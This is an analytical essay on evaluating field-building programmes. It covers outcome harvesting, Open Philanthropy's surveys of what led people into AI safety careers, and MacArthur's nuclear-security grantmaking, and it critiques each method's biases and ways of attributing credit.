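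Wilson-Grau and Britt don't report how many outcomes outsiders checked in either harvest, or how many the evaluators rejected or revised. Readers would most want these figures. If outsiders checked 50 outcomes and rejected ten, the remaining claims have passed a real test. If they rejected none, the grantees may have reported very carefully, or the checkers may have accepted claims too easily.

There is better evidence on advocacy evaluations as a group. *The effectiveness of support to lobby and advocacy* (Waddington, Umezawa and White, 2023) reviewed the evaluations of 32 programmes that the Dutch foreign ministry had supported from 2016 to 2020, at a cost of more than €1 billion. Outcome harvesting was the most common method, used alone or with another method in 19 of the 36 reports.

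The reviewers extracted 959 outcomes from programmes in the ministry's main advocacy fund and 184 from programmes on sexual and reproductive health. These figures cover every evaluation method, not only harvesting. In the main fund, 89 per cent of outcomes were positive, but the programme's contribution was unclear for 69 per cent of all outcomes. In the health programmes, 80 per cent were positive, and the contribution was unclear for 82 per cent of all outcomes.

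Waddington and his co-authors doubted that so much advocacy had succeeded, since most individual tactics fail, and concluded that the evaluations were missing failures. Their breakdown gives this some support. Among the evaluations in which they had at least medium confidence, 299 of 318 policy outcomes (94 per cent) were positive. Of the 17 outcomes for sexual and reproductive health itself, six were positive, eight showed no change and three were negative. Several of the health evaluations compared participants with similar people outside the programme, so they recorded disappointing results as well as good ones. Health is also harder to change than the wording of a policy, which could explain part of the difference, but the results fit the suspicion that evaluators find more failures when they decide in advance what to measure.

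### Why failures rarely appear

The method's main strength is that it finds results nobody planned. If the foundation had expected the fellowship to produce research papers, an evaluator checking only for expected results would miss the new course in Toronto. This matters for field-building because people who join a field may do useful work that its funders did not foresee.

Because outcome harvesting starts from changes in behaviour, it misses efforts that changed nothing, such as a course that no university adopted. Suppose also that 100 people complete a fellowship and 30 later take jobs in AI safety. A careful evaluator could write 30 accurate statements, and outsiders could confirm every one, even if all 30 graduates would have taken such jobs without the fellowship.

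A programme may also claim credit for abilities its participants already had. Waddington and colleagues found that many reports contained little information about what a programme had done locally before the results appeared, which made it hard to tell whether it had built local campaigners' skills or merely used them. One evaluation they quote attributed a success to the lobbying power the organisations already had, not to their training. A selective fellowship raises the same doubt, since its organisers choose people who are likely to do well.

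Informants can also exaggerate their own part without lying. Waddington and colleagues cite an evaluation of the World Bank's programme in the Philippines, which concluded that the Bank had been instrumental in getting the government to adopt a tax on alcohol and tobacco, and mentioned nobody else. A Harvard case study published the same year found that the president and the health ministry had led the policy, and listed the Bank among the supporters. The example illustrates why a harvester should speak to people independent of the programme, although the evaluation was not an outcome harvest.

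Substantiation is meant to provide that check, but Wilson-Grau and Britt let grantees recommend the people who carry it out, and also let donors or strategic allies choose them. There is good reason to ask these people, because they know the work well, but many of them will want it to look successful. In a tool from Outcome Harvesting (2025), a practitioners' website, a member of the programme's own staff coordinates substantiation during routine monitoring, and an external evaluator coordinates it during evaluations. The programme gives up the choice of substantiators only in the second case, and even then the evaluator may depend on the grantee for names.

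### Remedies that practitioners propose

Wilson-Grau and Britt want evaluators to ask grantees directly for negative outcomes, and to warn them that a list of pure successes will look either unbelievable or like a sign that they took too few risks. This is sensible, though a grantee can comply by admitting to something trivial. Wilson-Grau and Britt also think that honest reporting needs an environment in which nobody is punished for failure, which a foundation about to decide on a renewal will find hard to offer.

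A stronger remedy is to go back to the programme's theory of change and look for promised results that the programme did not achieve. Waddington and colleagues recommend this, and a field guide from the World Bank covers outcomes "achieved or not achieved, planned or unexpected". The evaluation then relies partly on plans, which the method otherwise sets aside, but this seems acceptable because the evaluator can still collect unexpected outcomes.

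The evaluator can also harvest changes that the programme did not cause. *Outcome harvesting*, a guide from the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, notes that a change may be negative or linked to other actors. If an evaluator first listed every new university course on AI safety and then asked which ones involved a graduate of the fellowship, the foundation would learn how much of the growth had happened without the fellowship.

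When there are too many outcomes to check, Wilson-Grau and Britt suggest substantiating a sample. One Dutch evaluation planned to check a representative sample of at least 12. Suppose a harvest has 200 statements and 40 are false. A random sample of 12 would miss every false statement only about 6 per cent of the time. If only ten are false, the sample would miss them all slightly more than half the time. So 12 clean results are good evidence against widespread error, provided that the evaluator draws the sample at random and the checkers would recognise a false claim. They are much weaker evidence if the grantee chooses which statements to check.

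Better interviews would also help. Waddington and colleagues found that interviewers often asked about the programme first and only then about achievements and their causes, which steers people towards crediting the programme. They point to the Qualitative Impact Protocol, in which, where possible, neither the interviewers nor the interviewees know which programme is being evaluated. The interviewers ask about everything that has driven a change and see whether interviewees mention the programme. This would be difficult in a small expert field, where people could often guess who had paid for the study.

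Evaluators still need to test rival explanations, which those in the Dutch review seldom did. None of the evaluations that relied on a small number of cases, including those that used contribution analysis, tried to rule out other causes. The reviewers caution that some low scores reflected thin reporting rather than poor work. They think evaluators could combine a harvest with contribution analysis, collecting many outcomes cheaply and then investigating a few in depth. An evaluator could choose those few by asking which pieces of evidence would have a high likelihood ratio.

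Outcome harvesting can still take considerable work. Changing the Way We Care (2025), a programme to reform the care of children, credits two consultants with leading the initial training and design and names 13 monitoring staff who worked on its harvests. Practitioners at a July 2026 meeting were still discussing how to make the method less demanding (William Davidson Institute, *July 17, 2026 Participatory Methods CoP Meeting Notes*, 2026).

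### Use in AI safety

No AI safety funder or programme is known to have used outcome harvesting under that name, though one could have done so privately. In its career surveys, Open Philanthropy also works backwards from results, but it starts with people already in the field and asks what led them there.

The nearest example in AI policy is *Insights from grantees* (2023), a report by the European AI & Society Fund, which supports civil society groups in Europe. It summarises what grantees reported in April 2023, shortly before the European Parliament voted on its position on the AI Act. The fund arranged their reflections under its own objectives and indicators, whereas a harvester would have started with the changes. The fund found that its funding had significantly increased the capacity of all the grantees. That may well be true, since money usually lets an organisation do more, but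 grantees reporting to their funder would probably have said much the same if the increase had been small.

A harvest could help an AI safety funder discover what its graduates have done in companies, universities and governments. It would be less suited to recording harm they prevented. Wilson-Grau and Britt accept that persuading someone not to act can be an important outcome, but admit it is awkward to describe as a change. If a graduate claimed to have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model, the evaluator would first need evidence that the company had intended to release it, such as a dated launch plan that it later withdrew.

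## Surveys of what led people into AI safety work

In 2020 and again in 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed a few hundred people in promising careers about what had led them there. It counted how often they credited particular groups, conferences, books and organisations, many of which it funded. Like outcome harvesting, the surveys traced changes back to what had contributed to them, but they relied on the people who had changed to do the tracing. No AI safety funder is known to have published a larger evaluation of its own field-building.

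Eli Rose and Claire Zabel ran the first survey in 2020, and Rose reported the results in a series of posts, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021). The survey targeted people doing "longtermist" work, meaning work intended to benefit the long-run future. Many worked, or planned to work, on risks from advanced AI. Others worked on biosecurity or on building up effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do whatever will help others most.

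### Choosing and weighting the respondents

The 2020 survey was by invitation only. Rose and Zabel asked well-connected advisers in AI safety, biosecurity, community-building and other fields to recommend people whose careers seemed especially valuable, and Zabel then adjusted the list. For borderline cases, Open Philanthropy asked the advisers to imagine that magic was about to bar the person from the field permanently, and to consider whether they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent it.

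Rose and Zabel also wanted respondents who had come to the advisers' attention, or risen in their estimation, since mid-2017, so that the answers would be about recent programmes. This only partly worked. The average respondent had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, and Rose thinks most of the effects in the data date from 2015 to 2018.

Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90 per cent) completed the survey, which probably took about three hours and earned them $200 for themselves or a charity. Rose points out that so few refusals can have done little to distort the results. But a high response rate does not correct any bias in the choice of whom to invite. The advisers could recommend only people they knew of, and some advisers worked for organisations that the respondents would be rating. Leaders of several of those organisations also commented on the draft questionnaire.

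The resulting group was unusual. According to Rose, 61 per cent had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and the group as a whole was much more involved in effective altruism than respondents to a survey open to the whole movement.

Open Philanthropy then gave each respondent a weight, its best guess at how much good that person's career would do. One adviser assigned a weight to each of the 217 respondents, using career details from the survey and comments from people who knew the respondents. Other advisers entered their own weights where they disagreed, and the team averaged the results after some adjustment. A respondent with a weight of 100 counted as much as two with weights of 50. Most weights were below 100, but a few were far higher. Six respondents who worked at or closely with Open Philanthropy all received the same weight, so the advisers didn't have to rank colleagues.

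Rose calls the weights guesswork and says the team would later have changed some of them substantially. People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights because they had had more time to do something impressive. As a check, the team repeated the analysis without the lowest-weighted 30 per cent of respondents, about whom it knew least, and the main results hardly changed. This is not very reassuring for the weighted results, since those respondents already counted for little in them. Leaving out the few people with the largest weights would have been more informative.

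### From life stories to scores

The questionnaire began with an open question in which respondents described how they had come to their work, then listed everything since their teenage years that had increased the good they expected to do. They were asked to compare themselves with people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates. Each person then picked the four most important factors from their list. The instructions encouraged them to look beyond effective altruism, and many named a supportive family or an open mind.

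Respondents listed 867 top factors in total. About 38 per cent were specific people or were among the organisations, writings and meeting places that Open Philanthropy had decided to track. A little under half of the factors, including vaguer answers such as "EA community", clearly had to do with effective altruism or related ideas.

Respondents saw a table of 34 "influences", including organisations, books, blogs, online forums and local groups, only after this. They marked how each had affected them, and Open Philanthropy turned the answers into points. "Slightly helped" was worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and the three matching degrees of hindrance were worth −1, −3 and −10. Respondents could use each of the two extreme answers at most three times. If someone gave several answers for one influence, the team averaged them.

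Here is the calculation for an invented conference that affected three respondents:

| Respondent | Answer | Points | Weight | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Helped a lot | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ben | Helped | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Chloe | Both "helped" and "slightly hindered" | (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | | 14 | | 1,080 |

The conference's final score is its share of the points for all influences. If all influences together had 700 points before weighting, the conference's 14 would be 2 per cent. Ana supplies 71 per cent of the conference's unweighted points and 93 per cent of its weighted points, so its weighted score depends almost entirely on her answer and on what the advisers think of her career.

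Respondents also named the three influences from the table that had helped them most, which gave Open Philanthropy four measures. Two came from answers people gave before seeing the table: how often an influence was among someone's top four factors, and how many people mentioned it at all. The other two, the points and the top three, came from answers people gave while looking at the table. Rose thought each measure had flaws and recommended giving them roughly equal weight.

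None of the four measures directly uses the information most relevant to a funder, which is whether something else would have had a similar effect if a given event had not happened. The instructions told respondents that later questions would ask about this. Their answers could have distinguished a group that changed someone's career from one the person happened to join along the way, but a top-four listing counts both the same.

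### A flatter spread than the funder expected

Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few field-building efforts had been more than 100 times as valuable as the rest. The results led them to think that value was spread more evenly. The highest-scoring influences had about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none had more than 10 per cent of the total.

The influences that did well on most of the measures were:

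- 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice;
- the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), mostly through its EA Global conferences;
- local and university effective altruism groups;
- the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford;
- the writings of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer, and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI.

OpenAI, the discussion forum LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, did as well on some measures but much worse on others.

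The flatter spread is one of the more valuable results because it contradicted something the funder had thought plausible, but the scoring explains part of it. A book that redirected someone's whole career could earn at most ten times as many points from that person as a podcast that helped slightly. The count of top-four factors has no such cap, but its numbers are small. Fewer than 16 people listed the third-ranked organisation, so it could not have been 100 times ahead of anything listed by only one respondent. The scores also leave out cost. A funder choosing its next grant would want to know what each influence achieved per dollar, and the spread on that measure could be much wider or narrower.

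The weights also affected the ranking. OpenAI did much better on the weighted measures because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer with increasing the good they did. If the advisers had thought that working at OpenAI was harmful, it would have ranked much lower on the same answers. The survey therefore cannot be used to test the funder's opinion of which careers are valuable, because that opinion determined both who was invited and how much their answers counted.

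Rose found that respondents mentioned 66 local groups, but those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44 per cent of all the points for groups, or 53 per cent after weighting. These groups were older than many of the others. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Running a group may well have deepened their commitment, but those who founded one must have been interested already.

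### What happened when respondents saw the funder's name

Open Philanthropy was itself one of the 34 influences. It ranked first or second on the two measures based on the list, but 13th or 15th on the two based on open questions. The same people answered both sets of questions, so the difference cannot be due to who took part.

Some of the gap may have arisen even if respondents answered honestly, because a list reminds people of things they had forgotten, and the funder behind a workshop is easy to overlook. Some respondents may also have given Open Philanthropy credit for other organisations on the list because it had funded them. But the organisation running the survey could identify respondents, and it was also a likely source of future grants for people in these careers. Rose advises readers to mostly ignore its ranking.

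He also suspects that some people, when asked whether an organisation helped them, instead answer whether they like it. This could affect any organisation on the list. Local groups, by contrast, fell from first or joint first on the open questions to fourth or seventh on the prompted ones. In a sample of 50 respondents that Rose examined closely, about a fifth contradicted themselves by choosing, at the end, an influence they had not named among their top four factors over one they had. Forgetting seems a weaker explanation here, since few people would need a list to recall one of the biggest influences on their career.

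The comparison suggests how much wording can matter, though it does not establish which ranking is right. Showing respondents an organisation's name was enough to move it by more than ten places. Most evaluations of field-building include only the prompted question, usually about the programme paying for the survey, so they have no unprompted ranking for comparison. The open questions are better but still not neutral, because respondents knew who was asking and roughly what the survey was about.

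### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023. Asya Bergal, who works on its field-building team, published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026). Her team calls field-building "capacity-building". The respondents included staff of AI companies and of technical, policy and field-building organisations, along with promising people early in their careers.

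Sixty per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding among the four most important influences on their careers. The question was again open-ended. The table gives a selection of the 329 respondents' answers.

| Influence | People who named it in their top four | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
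| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| MLAB or REMIX, technical bootcamps run by Redwood Research | 7 | 2% |
| SERI MATS, a research mentorship programme, now called MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGISF, an online course in AI safety | 5 | 2% |

Sixty per cent is a high figure, given that respondents could name only four influences and that partners, parents and natural curiosity were also possible answers. But it measures the popularity of the programmes Open Philanthropy funds, so it partly reflects how much of the field the funder supports. It does not show what the funding added to those programmes. If Open Philanthropy had made its first grant to 80,000 Hours shortly before the survey, everyone who named 80,000 Hours would still have counted towards the 60 per cent, even though the grant could not have affected them.

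The table also contains little about programmes specifically about AI safety. The bootcamps, the mentorship programme and the online course together account for at most 18 of the 329 people. This doesn't show that they failed, since they were small and new at the time, and some of the university groups were also about AI safety. But the evidence comes largely from the wider effective altruism movement, whereas the team's biggest grantees now include MATS and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

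Bergal acknowledges several of the survey's limits. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations. Respondents may have had Open Philanthropy's grantees in mind because they knew who was asking. She says the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but she does not explain how. She also warns that the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and that people now more often come to AI safety directly rather than through effective altruism.

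No newer survey of this kind seems to have appeared. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, but asked them what skills they needed. The published figures on what leads people into AI safety therefore mostly describe the period before ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation.

### Bergal's argument for more field-building

Bergal uses the surveys to support what she calls the multiplier effect. If a researcher spends a short time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety instead of on research, and the friend then spends a whole career in the field, the researcher has nearly doubled their own lifetime contribution. This works only if such efforts change careers, and Bergal takes the surveys as evidence that they do so predictably.

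She concludes that many of the people research and policy organisations are now hiring would do more good by starting field-building organisations or joining them early. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, so the argument is relevant to large sums as well as individual careers.

The multiplier shrinks quickly if the friend would have entered the field anyway. Bringing someone in six months early adds about 1 per cent to a 40-year career. If only the next five years matter, because powerful AI is coming soon, the same six months add 10 per cent, which is well worth having but still far from a doubling. Several people in the post describe an effect closer to this. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thought friends at Oxford had made her take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner, which led her to a summer fellowship. Her colleague Julian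 Hazell said he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, though a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster.

Bergal could not publish the survey's written answers, so she collected the stories of nine people, including Brewer. She says she picked them partly to illustrate her case. She chose people who had begun AI safety work within the past five years and whose work she considers valuable. Two of the nine work for Coefficient Giving, and others run or work for organisations it funds.

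The stories are still better evidence than the percentages in one respect, because some describe what would otherwise have happened. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". This is believable, since he developed its research plan and met some of its first staff during the programme. But he had been preparing for AI safety work for years, after someone gave him a book by Bostrom in his first week at university, so MATS may not have been decisive in his choice of field.

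Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Instead, he spent a year on AI safety internships. An evaluator could check the job offer, but it would be harder to say which programme led him into AI safety. Nanda mentions Harry Potter fan fiction he read at 14, a summer camp, a student group, a call with 80,000 Hours, the internships and a mentor at Anthropic. The call put him in touch with people in the field, but he already knew some of them.

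The surveys did not measure the value of research, so they cannot show that field-building beats it, even if field-building does change careers. Bergal admits that she has no rigorous way to compare the two. She relies on her own intuitions and those of four people outside field-building whom she quotes. All four are favourable to field-building, though Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, did not know how many of the people she has in mind would be capable of such work.

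Bergal also accepts that field-building can do harm, by misrepresenting ideas, putting off people who might have been sympathetic, or giving power to people who misuse it. She mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist donor later convicted of fraud. Her best guess is that the benefits have been much larger. One reader of the post objected that if field-building deserves credit for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, it has probably done more harm than good by speeding up AI. Someone replied that anyone who counts that harm must also count the wider movement concerned about catastrophic risks, without which the world would face those risks with less understanding.

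The surveys don't help settle this disagreement, because respondents reported what had increased the good they expected to do. Someone who joined an AI company to make it safer, but mainly helped it move faster, would still have reported a benefit.

### Would the answers have been the same anyway?

Students who already planned to work on AI safety may join a university group to meet others like them, and later name it among their top influences because they made friends there and heard about their first jobs. They might name it somewhat less often than students the group persuaded, so the answers are some evidence of the group's influence. But the survey doesn't include similar students who had no group to join, so it can't show how many would have entered the field anyway.

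Rose's figures allow a very rough comparison of this kind. MIT's group received much less credit than those at Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard and Stanford, and Rose saw room for it to do more. Yet Rose found that, relative to undergraduate numbers, MIT had produced respondents at about twice the rate of Oxford and Cambridge, while Harvard and Stanford were about level with those two. If groups were the main reason students entered these careers, we would expect MIT's rate to be lower than the others. The comparison doesn't show that groups have no effect, because MIT students are more technical and the advisers may have known more of them. But it suggests that a university can send many people into the field without a group that they remember as important.

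The survey does not include people who left the field or were put off entering it. Rose describes it as "primarily data about success stories" and expects it to reveal less about what drives people away. For nearly every influence, less than 10 per cent of the points came from answers saying that it had been a hindrance, even though the instructions encouraged frank criticism. People who had stayed would be likely to answer this way whether or not many others had been driven off. Nonlinear, an organisation that interviewed AI safety researchers about their paths into the field, also warned readers about survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from those who got through.

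Opening a survey to everyone solves only part of this problem. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* had about ten times as many respondents and asked what had harmed people's involvement, but people who have left a movement are unlikely to fill in its annual survey.

Answers about the best age to encounter effective altruism illustrate the difficulty. Respondents had first heard of it or related ideas at 20 on average, but thought 16 would have been best for them. Only five wished they had heard later. Rose recognised that respondents might want to seem like ideal members of the movement, or might remember their younger selves as more sympathetic than they were, but even allowing for this he became more optimistic about programmes for school pupils. However, someone who was put off by the ideas at 16 and avoided them afterwards would not be among the respondents at 25, so the survey could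 not measure how often an early introduction puts people off.

Recruiting respondents through the programmes under evaluation creates a further bias, because each programme tends to supply people who remember it well. The effect can be large. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users in 2022, 61 per cent said that it had influenced their careers more than any other effective altruism resource. In Open Philanthropy's survey a year later, 20 per cent named it among their top four influences of any kind. The questions differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but part of the gap surely comes from whom each organisation asked.

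A larger sample would not remove these biases. One reader told Rose that he had more statistical power than he thought, because each respondent had rated many influences and the survey had reached a large share of a small population. This is a fair point about precision, which would help an analyst detect, for example, a small difference between two books' ratings, but not determine whether either book had changed anyone's career.

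Rose and Zabel present the survey results as one of many inputs to their grantmaking and do not claim that the survey could settle such questions. Rose says the answers depend partly on how respondents are asked. His willingness to report that the funder fell from second place to 15th is a good reason to take the rest of his analysis seriously.

The surveys are most useful for finding programmes that did not matter much. If a programme had changed the careers of many people whom the funder values, at least a few of them should have named it when asked an open question. An expensive programme that almost nobody names has therefore failed a hoop test, provided that it had run long enough and the advisers knew the kind of people it served. The open answers can also reveal important influences the funder had overlooked. The 2020 answers revealed none, although a few respondents named the blog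 *Wait But Why*, which was not on the list.

Open Philanthropy published only the top ten scores on each measure from 2020, so outsiders can see which programmes respondents credited most but not which ones the funder supported to little apparent effect. It feared that readers would think worse of low-scoring organisations than the evidence justified. This concern is reasonable, given how much the scores depended on who the advisers happened to know and when each programme was active.

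## Theory-of-change milestones: checking the steps before the goal

Outcome harvesting and Open Philanthropy's surveys both work backwards from results to causes. A funder can also work forwards, by setting milestones along its theory of change and later checking whether they were reached. This tests the theory only if the funder has said in advance what would show it to be wrong. Otherwise, the theory may be no more than a diagram of what the funder hopes for.

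### Turning a plan into a test

Suppose a foundation wants to train 30 researchers in AI policy, hoping that governments will adopt rules that make a catastrophe less likely. It divides this plan into four steps and looks for a milestone for each, with a date and a result that would count as failure.

| Link in the chain | Milestone | Date | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training leads to careers | Graduates work on AI policy | End of 2028 | Fewer than 18 of the 30 |
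| Graduates gain officials' trust | Government offices ask graduates for advice | End of 2029 | Fewer than ten offices |
| Advice changes rules | New rules contain graduates' proposals | End of 2031 | No such rule |
| Rules reduce the risk | Nothing that anyone can observe | None | None |

Without a failure level, the foundation could call eight graduates in AI policy a promising start and 20 a success. To set the level, it has to estimate what would happen without the programme. If 12 of the 30 would probably have gone into AI policy anyway, 13 is a poor result. The last row is empty but worth keeping, because it shows which link the foundation cannot check.

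The foundation should then ask whether reaching one milestone makes the next more likely. Suppose 20 government offices take advice from graduates, and six of them adopt a rule that the graduates proposed. If five of 20 similar offices adopt much the same rule without advice, the advice probably made little difference, even though the foundation reached its first three milestones and could name six successes.

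Early milestones are usually the easiest to reach, so reaching them is weak evidence that the plan will work. Suppose each step depends on the one before, and the foundation gives the first milestone a 90 per cent chance, the second a 30 per cent chance if the first succeeds, and the third, changing a rule, a 20 per cent chance if the second succeeds. The chance of changing the rule is then 5.4 per cent at the outset. Reaching the first milestone raises it only to 6 per cent, while reaching the second raises it to 20 per cent. Because missing the first milestone would have ended the plan, but reaching it adds little support, it is a hoop test for the theory of change.

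Even a hard milestone doesn't show what caused it. A government might start asking graduates for advice because a scandal had made AI an urgent issue, and it might have asked other experts if there had been no graduates.

### Milestones for a whole field

A funder judging a whole field needs milestones that no grantee could reach alone. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) is a recent example of this approach. MacArthur, a large US foundation, had supported work on nuclear weapons for more than three decades and was leaving the field.

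The evaluators interviewed 68 people and used the Strong Field Framework, which assesses a field on five elements: shared identity, standards of practice, a knowledge base, leadership and grassroots support, and funding and supporting policy. They found that the nuclear field was good at producing and discussing research, so a funder who had only counted publications would have thought it was healthy. But its main organisations mostly worked separately, the same people had led it for decades, it had not built public support, and it was losing its largest foundation funder.

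Funders of a field can set several kinds of milestone:

- **People.** A funder can count how many people enter the field and how many stay. A few of MacArthur's grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, so a count of new entrants would have given too favourable a picture.
- **Institutions.** A funder can track whether research centres survive and grow. The MacArthur Foundation's *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* mentions Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, a tiny programme when the foundation began supporting it.
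- **Connections.** Here the question is whether researchers, campaigners and funders share plans and divide up the work, or merely attend the same meetings.
- **Funding.** The number of funders matters as well as the total, because a field that relies on one foundation can shrink quickly.
- **Standing with decision-makers.** Officials may seek the field's advice, legislators may borrow its wording, and senior people may or may not act on either.

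AI safety programmes publish counts of their graduates and audiences. These counts could serve as milestones for gaining people and standing if the programmes decided beforehand which numbers would mean failure.

A poorly designed scale can make nearly any field appear to advance. The 2024 evaluators rated four groups of MacArthur grants as showing no, some, mixed or good progress, with no rating for decline. They gave the only "good" rating to grants meant to keep ten core organisations going. All ten had taken steps to raise money elsewhere and nearly half had found some, but most still worried that they could not carry on as before. An organisation about to lose a major funder will look for others whatever its last grant was for, so only the money it finds is useful evidence.

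### The MacArthur Foundation's nuclear programme

MacArthur's main nuclear programme is one of the closest precedents for AI safety field-building, because it supported a small expert field trying to prevent a rare and enormous harm. The foundation called it a "Big Bet", its name for a large, time-limited programme. Between October 2014 and June 2020, the foundation made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations. Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020), of the evaluation firm ORS Impact, tested the programme's theory of change in *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*.

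MacArthur's ultimate goal was for countries to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate their stockpiles. It expected its grantees first to produce credible policy proposals, make officials more aware of nuclear issues and keep rival governments talking. By 2025, those results would help stabilise the "nuclear regime", meaning the treaties, rules and habits by which countries limit nuclear weapons. A stable regime would make it possible to negotiate an agreement on the materials by 2030.

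The theory of change listed four signs of a stable regime: no new nuclear-armed countries, no significant rise in the number of weapons, little or no erosion of treaties and norms, and statements and actions by policymakers suggesting they thought the regime was stable. These are real milestones because the world could fail to meet them. But the evaluators noted that nobody had said how stable the regime must be before an agreement became possible.

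#### How the evaluators gathered evidence

ORS Impact collected evidence from May 2019 to mid-2020. The MacArthur Foundation's *Measurement Approaches* lists 146 interviews: 87 with grantees, 14 with current or former fellows whom the foundation had helped place in congressional offices, 21 with US and European officials, and 24 with outside experts. About seven in ten interviews were with people whose work the foundation had paid for. Grantees had suggested most of the officials, and could decline to name anyone if an interview might harm a relationship. The evaluators acknowledged that grantees and fellows might exaggerate their influence to keep their funding.

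A survey of all the grantees was less useful, because only 53 of 118 answered the questions about long-term results. The evaluators also had two sources that did not depend on opinions of the grants. One subcontractor scored members of Congress on nuclear bills and votes across six Congresses, and another analysed their Twitter posts from 2016 to 2019.

These sources gave a less favourable picture than the interviews. Nuclear issues made up less than 1 per cent of what members said in public. The number who posted about them often and consistently rose from 17 to 27, but most of this group held positions that did not support the regime. The increase would still have met a milestone such as "more legislators engage with the issue", and a funder might have taken it for success.

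#### Early progress and a weaker regime

The table compares MacArthur's chain with what the evaluators reported in 2020.

| Step | Expected | Position in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy proposals, aware officials, continuing dialogue | Short term | Progress on many of these |
| A stable nuclear regime | By 2025 | Two signs steady and two worse |
| An agreement on weapons materials | By 2030 | Efforts towards a treaty had stalled |
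| No production and no stockpiles | After the agreement | Since 2015, enriched uranium down from about 1,370 to 1,315 tonnes and plutonium up from about 505 to 520 |

The numbers of nuclear-armed countries and weapons had not changed much, but Gienapp and her colleagues could find no link between this and the grants. The United States had withdrawn from the nuclear deal with Iran and from a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles, and had decided to leave the Treaty on Open Skies. The evaluators judged the regime "considerably weaker" than when the programme began. They saw no "clear line of sight" from the results so far to a stable regime by 2025 or an agreement by 2030.

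The evaluators thought the first link in the theory of change was sound, because grants had led to proposals, meetings and better-informed officials. The evidence for the next link was weak. Grantees could reach officials but seldom the presidents and ministers who made the decisions, and they could use a political opening but not create one. The evaluators also said they might have had too little data to detect a connection.

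The congressional fellowships show how hard it is to test a link. Senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the 15 nuclear bills in the Senate in the Congress that began in 2019. But a senator who already cares about nuclear weapons is more likely to want a nuclear specialist in the office, and the evaluators said they could not tell whether these members would have acted anyway. The data might have allowed a better test, because the bills and votes went back to 2009, before the fellowships existed, and the evaluators had identified members who were interested in hosting a fellow as well as those who did. Comparing the two groups before and after the fellowships began would have removed some of the doubt.

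Individual policy decisions gave somewhat better evidence. Grantees had argued for years against a plant in South Carolina that would have turned surplus plutonium into reactor fuel, and the government stopped the project in 2018. Officials confirmed that outside experts had shaped the debate. But the projected cost had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion by 2014, which would have been a good reason to cancel the project even without the grantees' advocacy.

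Gienapp and her colleagues called much of the progress on the regime "palliative", meaning that grantees had slowed a decline. One grantee defended work on the Iran deal by saying that a slow death was better than a quick one. This may be right, but an evaluator could make the same claim about nearly any programme in a field where things are getting worse. To test the claim, someone would have needed to forecast how quickly the deal would collapse without the grants.

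The evaluators would probably have reached much the same verdicts on the first and last steps even if the grants had made no difference. Policy institutes that are paid to write proposals usually write them. Grants worth less than $20 million a year could hardly have outweighed the decisions of the US and Russian governments, so the regime would probably have weakened even if every grant had been well spent. The missed milestone is good evidence that the plan was not going to reach its goal on time, but poor evidence about whether the grants did any good.

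#### Why MacArthur left, and what critics said

The evaluators suggested revising the theory of change, encouraging grantees to coordinate, and considering work to build public support. They did not recommend leaving the field, and they described MacArthur as well placed to protect the regime. The foundation nevertheless decided at the end of 2020 to stop making nuclear grants after a final $30 million, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*.

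According to the MacArthur Foundation, the evaluation was one of several inputs to its staff and board. Valerie Chang, the managing director in charge of the programme, gave similar reasons in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. She said data from several sources, including grantees and experts, had shown no clear path to the goal, and that both the grants and outside conditions were responsible. The time limit also mattered, because a Big Bet had to show at its midpoint that it could still succeed. A foundation with no deadline might have waited for a friendlier government.

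Michael Krepon, an arms-control analyst whose career and most recent book MacArthur had helped to fund, attacked the decision in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*. He thought the foundation had set itself an impossible test. It had bet on ending the production of weapons material and left when production continued, although large problems of this kind need constant management and rarely go away. He also believed that the foundation's new leaders preferred other causes, such as homelessness, which would persist too.

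Krepon is right that the goal was extremely ambitious, and Guthrie and her colleagues had warned against standards that nearly every grant fails. But he wanted to count every year without a nuclear war as a success for the funders. Nearly every grant would meet that standard, because most years would pass without a nuclear war whether or not the grants helped.

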